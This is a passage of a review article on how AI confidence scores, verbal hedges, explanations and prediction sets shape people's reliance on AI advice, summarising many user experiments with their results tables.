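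| AI's average confidence | Recognised the miscalibration, no help | Gain in accuracy, no help | Recognised it, with help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (calibrated) | – | 11.9 points | – | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 26% | 7.2 points | 74% | 8.0 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | 29% | 6.5 points | 76% | 7.0 points |

The miscalibrated scores reduced the benefit of advice by about 5 points, and telling people about the miscalibration restored almost none of that benefit. People who knew that their AI was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice but rejected more of its right advice. Their trust in its answers fell, although it was as accurate as the AI in the other groups. They learned from the warning that the scores were too high, but not how to interpret a score of 80%.

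Ten practice photographs are also too few to learn from. If an AI reports 80% confidence and gets seven out of ten right, it has made only one more mistake than expected. An AI that really was right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer right in about a third of such runs. Li and Steyvers's participants had five times as many rounds and a much larger distortion to detect. Relabelling the scores before users see them seems more promising than asking users to correct them.

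To decide when to follow an AI, people also need to judge their own accuracy, and the AI's confidence scores can distort that judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict incomes in three stages: alone, with an AI whose confidence averaged 80%, and alone again. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's level, whether it had started higher or lower, and stayed closer to that level when they worked alone again. Their accuracy did not change. In the first stage, more confident participants had been slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship disappeared in the later stages. Feedback after each decision reduced this shift in confidence.

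### Overstating confidence on purpose

If people respond too weakly to good advice, a designer could exaggerate its confidence to compensate. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated before it was exaggerated.

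1. They recorded how people revised their answers after advice. About half of the time, people did not revise at all.
2. They trained a model to predict whether a given person would revise an answer, and by how much.
3. They used this model to search for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would improve people's final answers most. The distortion multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. Adding 1, for example, turns 60% into 80% and 90% into 96%.
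4. They tested the chosen distortion on new participants, who saw either the original or the exaggerated scores.

Exaggerated scores led to more accurate final answers on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, the advantage was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Exaggeration keeps the scores in the same order, so it worsens calibration without reducing discrimination.

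This worked at least partly because the AI was more accurate than people on every task. It was 90% accurate on paintings, compared with 64% for people alone, and 78% accurate on sarcasm, compared with 73%. Getting people to follow a more accurate AI more often raises their accuracy even if they catch none of its mistakes. The researchers' simulations predicted a gain of 3.1 points for an AI with 85% accuracy but only 0.7 for one with 75%. In the city-photograph experiment, where the AI was 70% accurate and people alone about 65%, overconfidence reduced the benefit of advice. The two results are compatible if exaggerated confidence helps only when the AI is much more accurate than people.

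Exaggeration may also stop working once people notice it. Li and Steyvers's participants received feedback and learned to discount an overconfident AI, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions. They also acknowledge that the distortion can mislead users and say their methods are not suitable for practical use.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether calibrating a model changes people's decisions. They asked 150 people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, and 175 people how likely they were to approve a loan after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. People's decisions matched the calibrated scores about as closely as the uncalibrated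 ones.

The researchers then stretched the calibrated scores toward 0% and 100% to offset a tendency described by prospect theory. The theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The researchers' formula displays 80% as about 94% and 20% as about 13%. In both tasks, decisions matched the stretched scores significantly better than the calibrated ones, although people did not report more trust in the model.

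The rain task had no right answer, because nobody specified how much harm rain would do to the activity, so a closer match does not show that decisions improved. Stretching also spreads the scores out, which can raise a correlation without changing how people use them. The finding that calibration alone had little effect comes from versions with only 30 or 35 participants each, and the original errors were not large. A small effect would be expected if users lose little from a sizeable calibration error, which Hullman and colleagues argue is possible on theoretical grounds.

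### Accuracy on similar cases

Another option is to show how often the model has been right on similar cases. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, recommend this for medical systems based on an experiment with 272 people. They report that showing the model's accuracy on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not.

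The original report of the experiment, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), is less favourable. Lay participants predicted whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, and got feedback after each case. The AI was right in 32 cases. The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the AI would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the display showed how often the AI had been right for each person's group.

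| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

People shown the ordinary confidence score did at least as well as people shown accuracy on similar cases. Both groups did significantly better than people without AI, although the researchers recruited that comparison group separately rather than by random assignment. The confidence-score group averaged slightly more than the 80% they would have scored by always following the AI.

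Behzad and colleagues designed the signals to mislead people on half of the AI's eight errors. When the signal correctly showed doubt, the confidence score and accuracy on similar cases each reduced the odds that people would follow the wrong answer by about 40 to 45%, compared with showing only the answer. When the signal was falsely reassuring, the confidence score multiplied those odds by 2.8 and accuracy on similar cases multiplied them by 1.9. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

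*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) also supports the general idea. It reports that 225 people in three domains made better decisions when they saw descriptions of how a model performs on particular kinds of case. A doctor may find a description such as "often misses small tumours behind the heart" easier to act on than a percentage. But the income experiment gives no good reason to prefer the similar-case figure to a confidence score.

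### Where a score can improve decisions

These experiments disagree partly because they compared different things. When advice with a measure of confidence was compared with advice without one, Zhang and colleagues found no significant gain and Marusich and colleagues found a small one. The puzzle and city-photograph experiments found larger effects, but they compared good signals with bad ones. Their results show that a bad signal does harm, but not how much a good one helps compared with no signal.

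The experiments also differed in how much people could contribute when the AI was unsure. The two income experiments are the most useful to compare because both used census data and gave feedback after every case. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people were 10 points less accurate than the AI overall and less accurate at every confidence level, and the confidence score did not help. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, people were only 2 points less accurate than the AI, and those who saw the score did 3.5 points better than those who saw the AI's answer alone. People have more to gain from knowing when to switch if they and the AI are equally accurate but are right on different cases.

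How well confidence scores separate the AI's correct answers from its errors, called discrimination, also limits how much they can help. In *Beyond Accuracy*, an AI with almost perfect discrimination helped people greatly even though it was slightly less accurate than they were. In Behzad and colleagues' study, the scores were misleading on half of the AI's errors, which left much less room for improvement.

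Before showing doctors a confidence score, a hospital could therefore check how accurate they are on the scans where the model is least confident. If they are more accurate than the model on those scans, the score can improve their decisions. If not, it can raise accuracy only if it leads them to follow the model more often, order another test or ask a colleague. Participants in these experiments could not order another test or ask a colleague.

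## Experiments on doubt expressed in words

Chatbots usually express doubt in words rather than percentages. Psychologists studied how people interpret phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" long before language models began to use them.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gives each of its probability words an official range. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–100% and "very likely" as 90–100%. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) instead uses "likely" for 66–90%, and NATO uses it for 60–90%.

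The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people what numbers they attached to the IPCC's probability words. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* sums up the results. People's numbers often fell outside the IPCC's ranges, and giving them the IPCC's table helped only slightly. The meanings of different words overlapped, and people sometimes ranked the words differently from the IPCC. People also took words for high probabilities to mean lower ones than the IPCC intended, and words for low probabilities to mean higher ones.

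According to *Verbal probabilities*, people also interpret the same word differently depending on how severe or memorable the outcome is, so a "likely" infection and a "likely" death may suggest different numbers. Many organisations still prefer words because numbers can give a false impression of precision. But the vagueness of words matters when a decision depends on a threshold. A doctor who orders a biopsy only if the chance of cancer is above 80% cannot tell from "likely" whether to order one.

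Small changes in wording can also affect whether people follow an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on trivia answers that began with different phrases:

| Opening of the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
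| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences may be chance, though the large ones are not. Most people ignore an answer that comes with "I'm not sure", which is among the hedges that chat models produce most often. If a model uses it for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, most people will discard an answer that is probably correct.

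### Hedges placed at random

Hedges can improve decisions even if they don't indicate which answers are wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four.

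One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For the other two groups, the researchers added a hedge to a randomly chosen half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or in impersonal terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
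| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, while impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that were not significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results do not establish that first-person hedges work better.

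The averages for first-person hedges imply that agreement with the AI's wrong answers fell from about two-thirds to about half, while agreement with its right answers barely changed. The hedges were placed at random, so people must have found the errors some other way. They reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. But their accuracy was similar on both (76% and 74%), so the hedges seem to have made them more careful throughout the session.

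In this experiment, seeing the AI's answers without hedges also made people less accurate than having no AI. Nearly all of the people without AI searched the web, and they took less time per question. With first-person hedges, people were about as accurate as those without the AI. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, people would have had few errors to find, and random hedges would probably have slowed them down for little benefit.

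### What readers infer from an explanation

A useful hedge should appear when the model's answer is likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence reaches the reader. They took confidence from the token probabilities of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's confidence.

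The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The AUC for the readers' estimates was only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This overestimate may have been inflated because the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly, and readers could not have known that from the explanations.

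In a second experiment, with another 179 people, the researchers varied the confidence expressed in the model's output ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34.

Stronger wording raised people's confidence in the answer, as intended, but so did longer explanations. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. The extra text did not help them find errors. Their AUC for detecting errors was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical analysis gave evidence of no difference.

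Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the ratings people gave when the phrase they saw happened to match, such as "not sure" when the model's probability was low. These ratings were better calibrated than those given with ordinary explanations, and they better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because no participant saw matched wording throughout. People who did might learn to rely on it more, as participants in Li and Steyvers's experiments did with confidence scores.

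In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose a final answer. Matched wording helped them judge the AI but did not make their answers more accurate. When people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They recognised doubtful answers but did not know better ones, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with confidence scores. Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could look up the answer.

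### Marking doubtful words, steps or answers

A long answer may mix sound facts with invented ones, so a single hedge gives the reader little help in finding the errors. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three places to show doubt. They gave 192 people eight medical questions from the collection Kim and colleagues used, with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them right and four wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or search the web in a panel beside it.

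One group saw no sign of doubt. The others saw it at one of three levels:

- **Whole answer:** a bar showed one uncertainty percentage for the entire response.
- **Relations:** a diagram split the response into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Tokens:** red shading marked individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

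| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | no significant change | no significant change | 61.7% |
| Relations | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Tokens | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Token marks were meant to encourage caution, but they made people agree with the AI more. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points on both right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses cancelled out. The shading may have marked only choices of wording, or it may have made the unshaded text look reliable, but the experiment did not test either explanation.

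Relation marks reduced checking, mainly when the AI was right. People who saw them searched the web for 16% of the questions the AI got right and 34% of those it got wrong. The second figure is about the average for people who saw no uncertainty. The diagram therefore seems to have prevented some unnecessary searches, but it did not help people reject wrong answers. They accepted 52% of them, the same share as people without the diagram. Marks on relations and on whole answers also made people less confident in their own final answers.

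The displays differed in more than where the doubt appeared, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of placement. The token marks came from word probabilities, while the other two displays used percentages that the model stated itself. The relation display also rearranged the explanation into arguments for and against. One participant who saw it did no checking because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information", so this participant was reacting to the summary rather than the percentages.

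### Hedging the right answers

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much it matters that an AI hedges the right cases. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which piece to place but cannot see the AI's board. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are several, the AI may pick the wrong one and report only that it has placed the piece. The 210 participants took the instructing player's role, read the AI's messages and chose whether to accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

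The AI, GPT-4.1, placed the right piece in only about 36% of these moves. Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves. The last column below estimates how many of 100 moves people would handle correctly, by accepting right moves and not accepting wrong ones.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Handled correctly, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42 |
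| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A description such as "pink, with a clockwise spiral" let them compare the AI's choice with what they had meant, which helped even though the description expressed no doubt. Adding well-placed hedges let people do about as well as those who could see the board.

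The researchers added these hedges only to wrong moves, which they could do only because they knew which moves were wrong. A working system would have to use something like the fourth version, which added a hedge whenever the model's own estimates were spread over many pieces. Of the moves this rule picked out, 69% were wrong, barely more than the roughly 64% expected from picking moves at random. When the rule hedged a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, people distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than with the description alone, and perhaps worse.

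People also responded to the absence of a hedge. With well-placed hedges, they accepted fewer of the wrong moves that had no hedge (37%, against 51% with the description alone), which resembles the general caution in Kim and colleagues' experiment. With hedges from the model's own uncertainty, they accepted slightly more of the errors that the rule missed (62%, against 56%). The researchers did not report a test of either difference. The second would be dangerous if it holds up, because people may take the lack of a hedge to mean that the system has checked the move.

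People in the experiment judged recorded moves, and their choices had no consequences. In a live game, a hedge could lead to a conversation that corrects the mistake, but the models rarely started one themselves. When the researchers replayed the game's instructions with images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time and GPT-5 16.7%.

### Explaining where the doubt comes from

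An AI that expresses uncertainty could also say whether it comes from noise in the world or from gaps in its own knowledge. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond differently to the two explanations. In their first experiment, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a price range from a simulated AI, and could then revise their estimates. Half were told that the range reflected "data uncertainty", meaning noise, and half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty".

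The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (middle of the AI's range − first estimate).

Someone who starts at $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and moves to $350,000 has a weight of 0.5. People relied less on the AI when its range was wider or already included their first estimate. The explanation for the uncertainty made no significant difference. Reliance seemed to fall faster as the range widened when the explanation was the AI's lack of knowledge, but this could be chance (p = 0.08).

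In the second experiment, another 80 people saw price ranges for 16 apartments. Half also saw a separate rating for each source of doubt, from "very low" to "very high". These ratings did not significantly change the average weight of advice, which was 0.45 with them and 0.48 without. Higher ratings reduced reliance by similar amounts for both sources. When both ratings were "very high", people ignored the advice completely at least half the time.

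In an exploratory analysis, people who saw separate ratings of noise and lack of knowledge rejected the advice outright more often when noise was high than those who saw only the range (p = 0.026). The result for lack of knowledge was similar but not statistically significant (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues suggest that the ratings led people to examine the advice more critically. Another possible explanation is that two warnings discourage people more than one.

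In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs. Both explanations reduced reliance compared with advice that mentioned no uncertainty, but noise reduced it more than lack of knowledge did. Holstein and colleagues found no significant difference, and the weak trend in their first experiment went the other way. In their second experiment, average reliance fell somewhat faster as noise increased, which hints at the same pattern Asrzad and colleagues found. Asrzad and colleagues may have detected a small effect because their sample was larger, or people may think about insurance costs differently from house prices.

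Participants in Holstein and colleagues' experiments had no reason to treat the two explanations differently. In the first experiment, the simulated AI's error depended only on the width of the range, not on the stated cause. Participants also could only revise a price, whereas the distinction is most useful to someone who can choose between actions, such as ordering a biopsy or getting a second opinion.

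### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Research on how scientists and officials communicate evidence gives developers little reason to worry that users will generally lose trust in a system that admits doubt. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust in the source. The effect was not significant in 23 of them. The seven studies without major flaws in method also showed no overall effect. However, most of the 28 studies used invented communicators, and people may react differently to a source they know.

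An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, argue that readers' prior beliefs matter, and expected admitting doubt to reduce trust more when the evidence supports what readers already believe. The effect may also differ between aspects of trust. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites research in which admitting doubt made a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent.

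The kind of doubt makes a small difference. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and reported effects as d, a measure much like Hedges' g. Admitting a lack of knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09) and did not significantly change attitudes. Reporting that experts disagree slightly worsened attitudes (d = −0.12) without affecting credibility, and so did reporting technical uncertainty (d = −0.15). *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, an earlier review, describes a study in which disagreement among experts reduced credibility compared with agreement that the matter was uncertain. The effects in the meta-analysis are all small enough that a designer could reasonably give more weight to whether the message helps people decide.

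Expressing uncertainty in vague words seems to reduce trust more than expressing it in numbers. Across the four experiments pooled in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, a verbal statement of doubt increased perceived uncertainty about twice as much as a numerical range (d = 0.88 against 0.43). In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a survey of 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found that a range around COVID-19 figures may slightly reduce trust in the figures but does not affect trust in their source. According to Scimex's summary of that research, *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, saying only that a figure "could be higher or lower" did reduce trust in the source.

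Most of these studies measured trust soon after a single message, but a source that hides its doubts may lose more trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues on COVID-19 vaccines. People trusted an official less after learning that a vaccine worked less well than the official had told them, but the drop was smaller if the official had admitted uncertainty at the start.

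Trust in a source is also a poor measure of whether its message helps. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the AI (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges) but raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points. The hedges did not change how competent or honest people thought the AI was. Being less willing to use it was sensible, because the AI was wrong half the time.

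Poelitz and colleagues found a similar conflict between comfort and good decisions. When participants rated how smooth the interaction was on a five-point scale, the original messages scored highest, at 4.08, although people who saw them accepted nearly four in five wrong moves. The two versions that led to the best decisions scored lowest, at 3.29 with well-placed hedges and 3.00 with a view of the board. A developer who chose between the five versions by user ratings would pick the one that led to the worst decisions. Training on human preferences could have the same effect. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people prefer long, detailed explanations, so models trained on those preferences may learn to sound more convincing than their accuracy justifies.

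## Experiments on ranges, prediction sets and forecast displays

### Weather, buses and hurricanes

Weather forecasters gave people probabilities and ranges long before AI advisers existed. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had participants decide whether to salt roads against ice. Salting cost money, but a freeze on unsalted roads cost more. Some participants saw only the forecast low temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing. Those who saw the probability made better decisions and trusted the forecast more, and forecast errors harmed their decisions less.

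The probability helps because the decision depends on a threshold. If a freeze on unsalted roads costs six times as much as salting, it pays to salt whenever the chance of a freeze is above one in six. A forecast low of 1°C does not show whether the chance is that high. Marusich and colleagues cite four weather papers, including a later article by Joslyn and LeClerc, as evidence that people decide better with well-calibrated probabilities than with plain forecasts.

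Bus passengers face a similar trade-off between waiting too long and missing the bus. In *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), Kay, Kola and colleagues introduced the quantile dotplot, which shows possible arrival times as stacked, equally likely dots. If five of 50 dots lie before 8:10, the bus has a 10% chance of coming before then. People's estimates of such chances varied less with dots than with a smooth curve.

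Fernandes, Walls and colleagues then tested decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). Participants earned more if they timed their trips to the bus well. With a 50-dot plot, their choices had an expected payoff of 97% of the best possible, 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time, and were more consistent. A cumulative probability curve worked nearly as well. Text statements did worse, and their effect depended on which probability they gave.

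A range can also mislead people about what varies. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around a storm's forecast path, wide enough to contain the storm's centre about two-thirds of the time. The cone widens because the position is harder to predict further ahead. In *Effects of Ensemble and Summary Displays on Interpretations of Geospatial Uncertainty Data* (2017), Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr compared the cone with a display of many possible paths. People who saw the cone were more likely to think the storm itself would grow. The separate paths gave people a better idea of the probabilities, but they expected too much damage at a place if one of the lines crossed it. Savelli and Joslyn found in 2013 that some people also misread drawn temperature ranges, taking the two ends for the day's low and high.

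### Lists that lengthen when the model is unsure

A prediction set can avoid this mistake because it names the possible answers, but the person still has to choose one. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether it helps if the list gets longer when the model is less sure. They gave each of 450 people one of three tasks. On each task, a third of the people worked alone, a third always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set of varying length. They matched the coverage of the two kinds of list as closely as they could.

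| Task | Possible answers | Average length of set | Coverage, fixed list of three | Coverage, set | Model's top answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 1.68 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 83.3% |
| Emotion in an online comment | 10 | 2.49 | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.2% |
| Type of name in a sentence | 20 | 1.82 | 98.3% | 98.2% | 91.1% |

The screen stated the coverage (for example, "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of"), and participants learned the right answer after every case. In all three tasks, they were significantly more accurate with the sets than with the fixed lists or working alone. In the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. Neither the sets nor the fixed lists consistently made them faster.

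*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two hypothetical users. One always recognises the right answer when it is listed, so their accuracy equals the coverage. The other picks from the list at random. With the fixed lists of emotions, the first would score about 94% and the second about 31%. Real participants scored 55%, which is closer to random guessing from the list.

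Participants would have scored 67% by always giving the model's top answer, but they could not do that because the lists did not show which answer was most likely. A set with only one answer reveals the top answer, and Cresswell and colleagues found that sets helped most in those cases. Part of the sets' advantage may therefore come from revealing the model's top answer when it is very likely to be right, which a fixed list of three never does. To test this, an experiment has to compare sets against a display of the model's top answer and its score.

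### Ordinary and corrupted images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 599 people. Each participant labelled 16 photographs, choosing from a searchable list of 1,000 labels. They saw either no AI output, the top answer with its score, the top ten answers with their scores, or a prediction set designed to include the correct label for 95% of images. The sets listed likelier answers first but showed no scores. Three-quarters of each person's photographs had heavy blur, frost or snow added, and the model had not been calibrated for these changes.

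The researchers also sorted the images by difficulty for the model and by the length of the set. An image was "hard" if the model gave the true label a probability below about one half. The table shows the estimated accuracy of people's answers where the paper states it for all three AI displays:

| Images | Average set length | Top answer and score | Top ten and scores | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
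| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Prediction sets did best on hard images and worst on easy corrupted ones. On ordinary hard images, long sets lowered accuracy to 52.8%. People without AI scored 23.6% on hard corrupted images whose prediction sets were shorter and 52.2% on those whose sets were longer. The longest sets were therefore no better than showing no set, while showing the top ten answers did considerable harm.

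This pattern partly follows from how the researchers defined difficulty. The model's top answer was right on every easy image, so a longer list could only add wrong options. The top answer was right for only 1 of the 20 hard corrupted images. A hospital could not use the same split to decide which display to show, because the split depends on knowing the true answer. Each row also covers only 10 or 20 images. Over all the images, people scored 66% with sets, 64% with the top ten, 63% with the top answer and 41% alone, but these averages depend on the mix of images the researchers chose.

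The results on corrupted images also depended on the prediction sets working where their coverage was not guaranteed. The sets grew much longer and contained the true label for 18 of the 20 hard images, while the top-ten lists contained it for only 8. Zhang and colleagues report coverage of about 80% on other samples of corrupted images. If a change in the images did not lengthen the sets, a doctor would see short sets that often leave out the right diagnosis.

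People who saw a list of possible answers mostly chose from it. On ordinary images, 90% of those who saw prediction sets and 95% of those who saw the top ten chose all their answers from the list. Among people who saw a single top answer, only 39% always accepted it, and this group used the search tool more. A list can therefore narrow what people consider even when they are free to ignore it.

### Choosing only from the list

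*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested the effect of requiring people to choose from the model's list of categories. In the experiment, 2,751 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as "dog" or "truck". People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model alone 84.8%. In the strict version, participants could choose only a listed category. In the lenient version, an "Other" option also let them pick any unlisted category.

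People were more accurate with the strict version at every coverage level that gave competitive results. With the lenient version, they sometimes found the right answer when it was not on the list, but they more often answered wrongly when it was on the list. Some of those errors were wrong picks from the list, which the strict version would not have prevented, so the counts explain only part of the difference.

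The strict version also lets designers choose the coverage that makes people most accurate, instead of fixing it at 90%. Accuracy is the share of lists with the right answer multiplied by how often people then pick it. The numbers below are invented to show the trade-off:

| Coverage | Right when the answer is listed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 84% | 83% |
| 95% | 93% | 88% |
| 86% | 98% | 84% |

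A list can be too long to rule out enough wrong answers or too short to include the right one often enough. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez find the best coverage level by testing different levels on people and recording how often they succeed. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that other kinds of set can lead to higher accuracy than conformal ones. For example, if a doctor often confuses scars with tumours but never confuses tuberculosis with either, removing "scar" may help more than removing "tuberculosis". The researchers' method for building such sets did better than conformal prediction in simulations based partly on real people's answers.

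Restricting people to a list of options harms some who would have been right alone. If the list omits the right answer in 5 of 100 cases, and the person would have answered 3 of those correctly without it, the list causes three errors. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) describes a way to keep the share of such errors below a chosen limit, such as 1% or 5%. On the same kind of distorted photographs, every system that removed any options caused some of these errors, and there was a trade-off between limiting them and raising accuracy. The main estimates assume that removing wrong options never makes a person miss an answer they would otherwise have found. Experiments cannot check this directly, because nobody can answer the same case for the first time both with and without the list.

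The harm matters more in medicine than in sorting photographs, because a doctor often has information about a patient that the model does not have. The participants saw the same picture that the model used, so they had few good reasons to override the list.

### Restricting a series of decisions

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to choices that affect later ones. In its experiment, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. On a grid of 100 squares, they chose one burning square at a time to put out while the fire spread. An AI scored every burning square from 0 to 1, and players could choose only squares within an allowed gap of the best score. With a gap of 0, the AI in effect decided alone, and with a gap of 1, players could choose freely.

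With the best gap, around 0.1, players lost about 30% fewer squares than people who played freely and 2.3% fewer than the AI alone. The AI alone therefore lost about 28% fewer squares than people who played freely, so nearly all of the improvement came from the AI. The 2.3% figure is also uncertain, because the researchers tried 45 gaps and choosing the best one afterwards tends to overstate its advantage. Still, people who could choose among a few good moves slightly improved on an AI that was much better than they were, without having to judge when to trust it.

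Two later proposals give the person a larger role. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person first lists the answers they consider possible, and an algorithm combines that list with the model's output into a joint set. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends this to several rounds. A doctor could then keep a diagnosis on the list because of information the model doesn't have. The result is still a set, so someone has to make the final choice.

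### Warning, narrowing or restriction?

A prediction set might improve decisions in three ways. Its length could warn people that a case is difficult, it could remove wrong options, or it could stop people from overriding the model. Only the comparison between strict and lenient lists isolates one of these effects, because it used the same pictures and sets and mainly changed whether people could choose an answer outside the list. People were more accurate with the strict version, which shows that preventing overrides helped, at least when the model was more accurate than they were.

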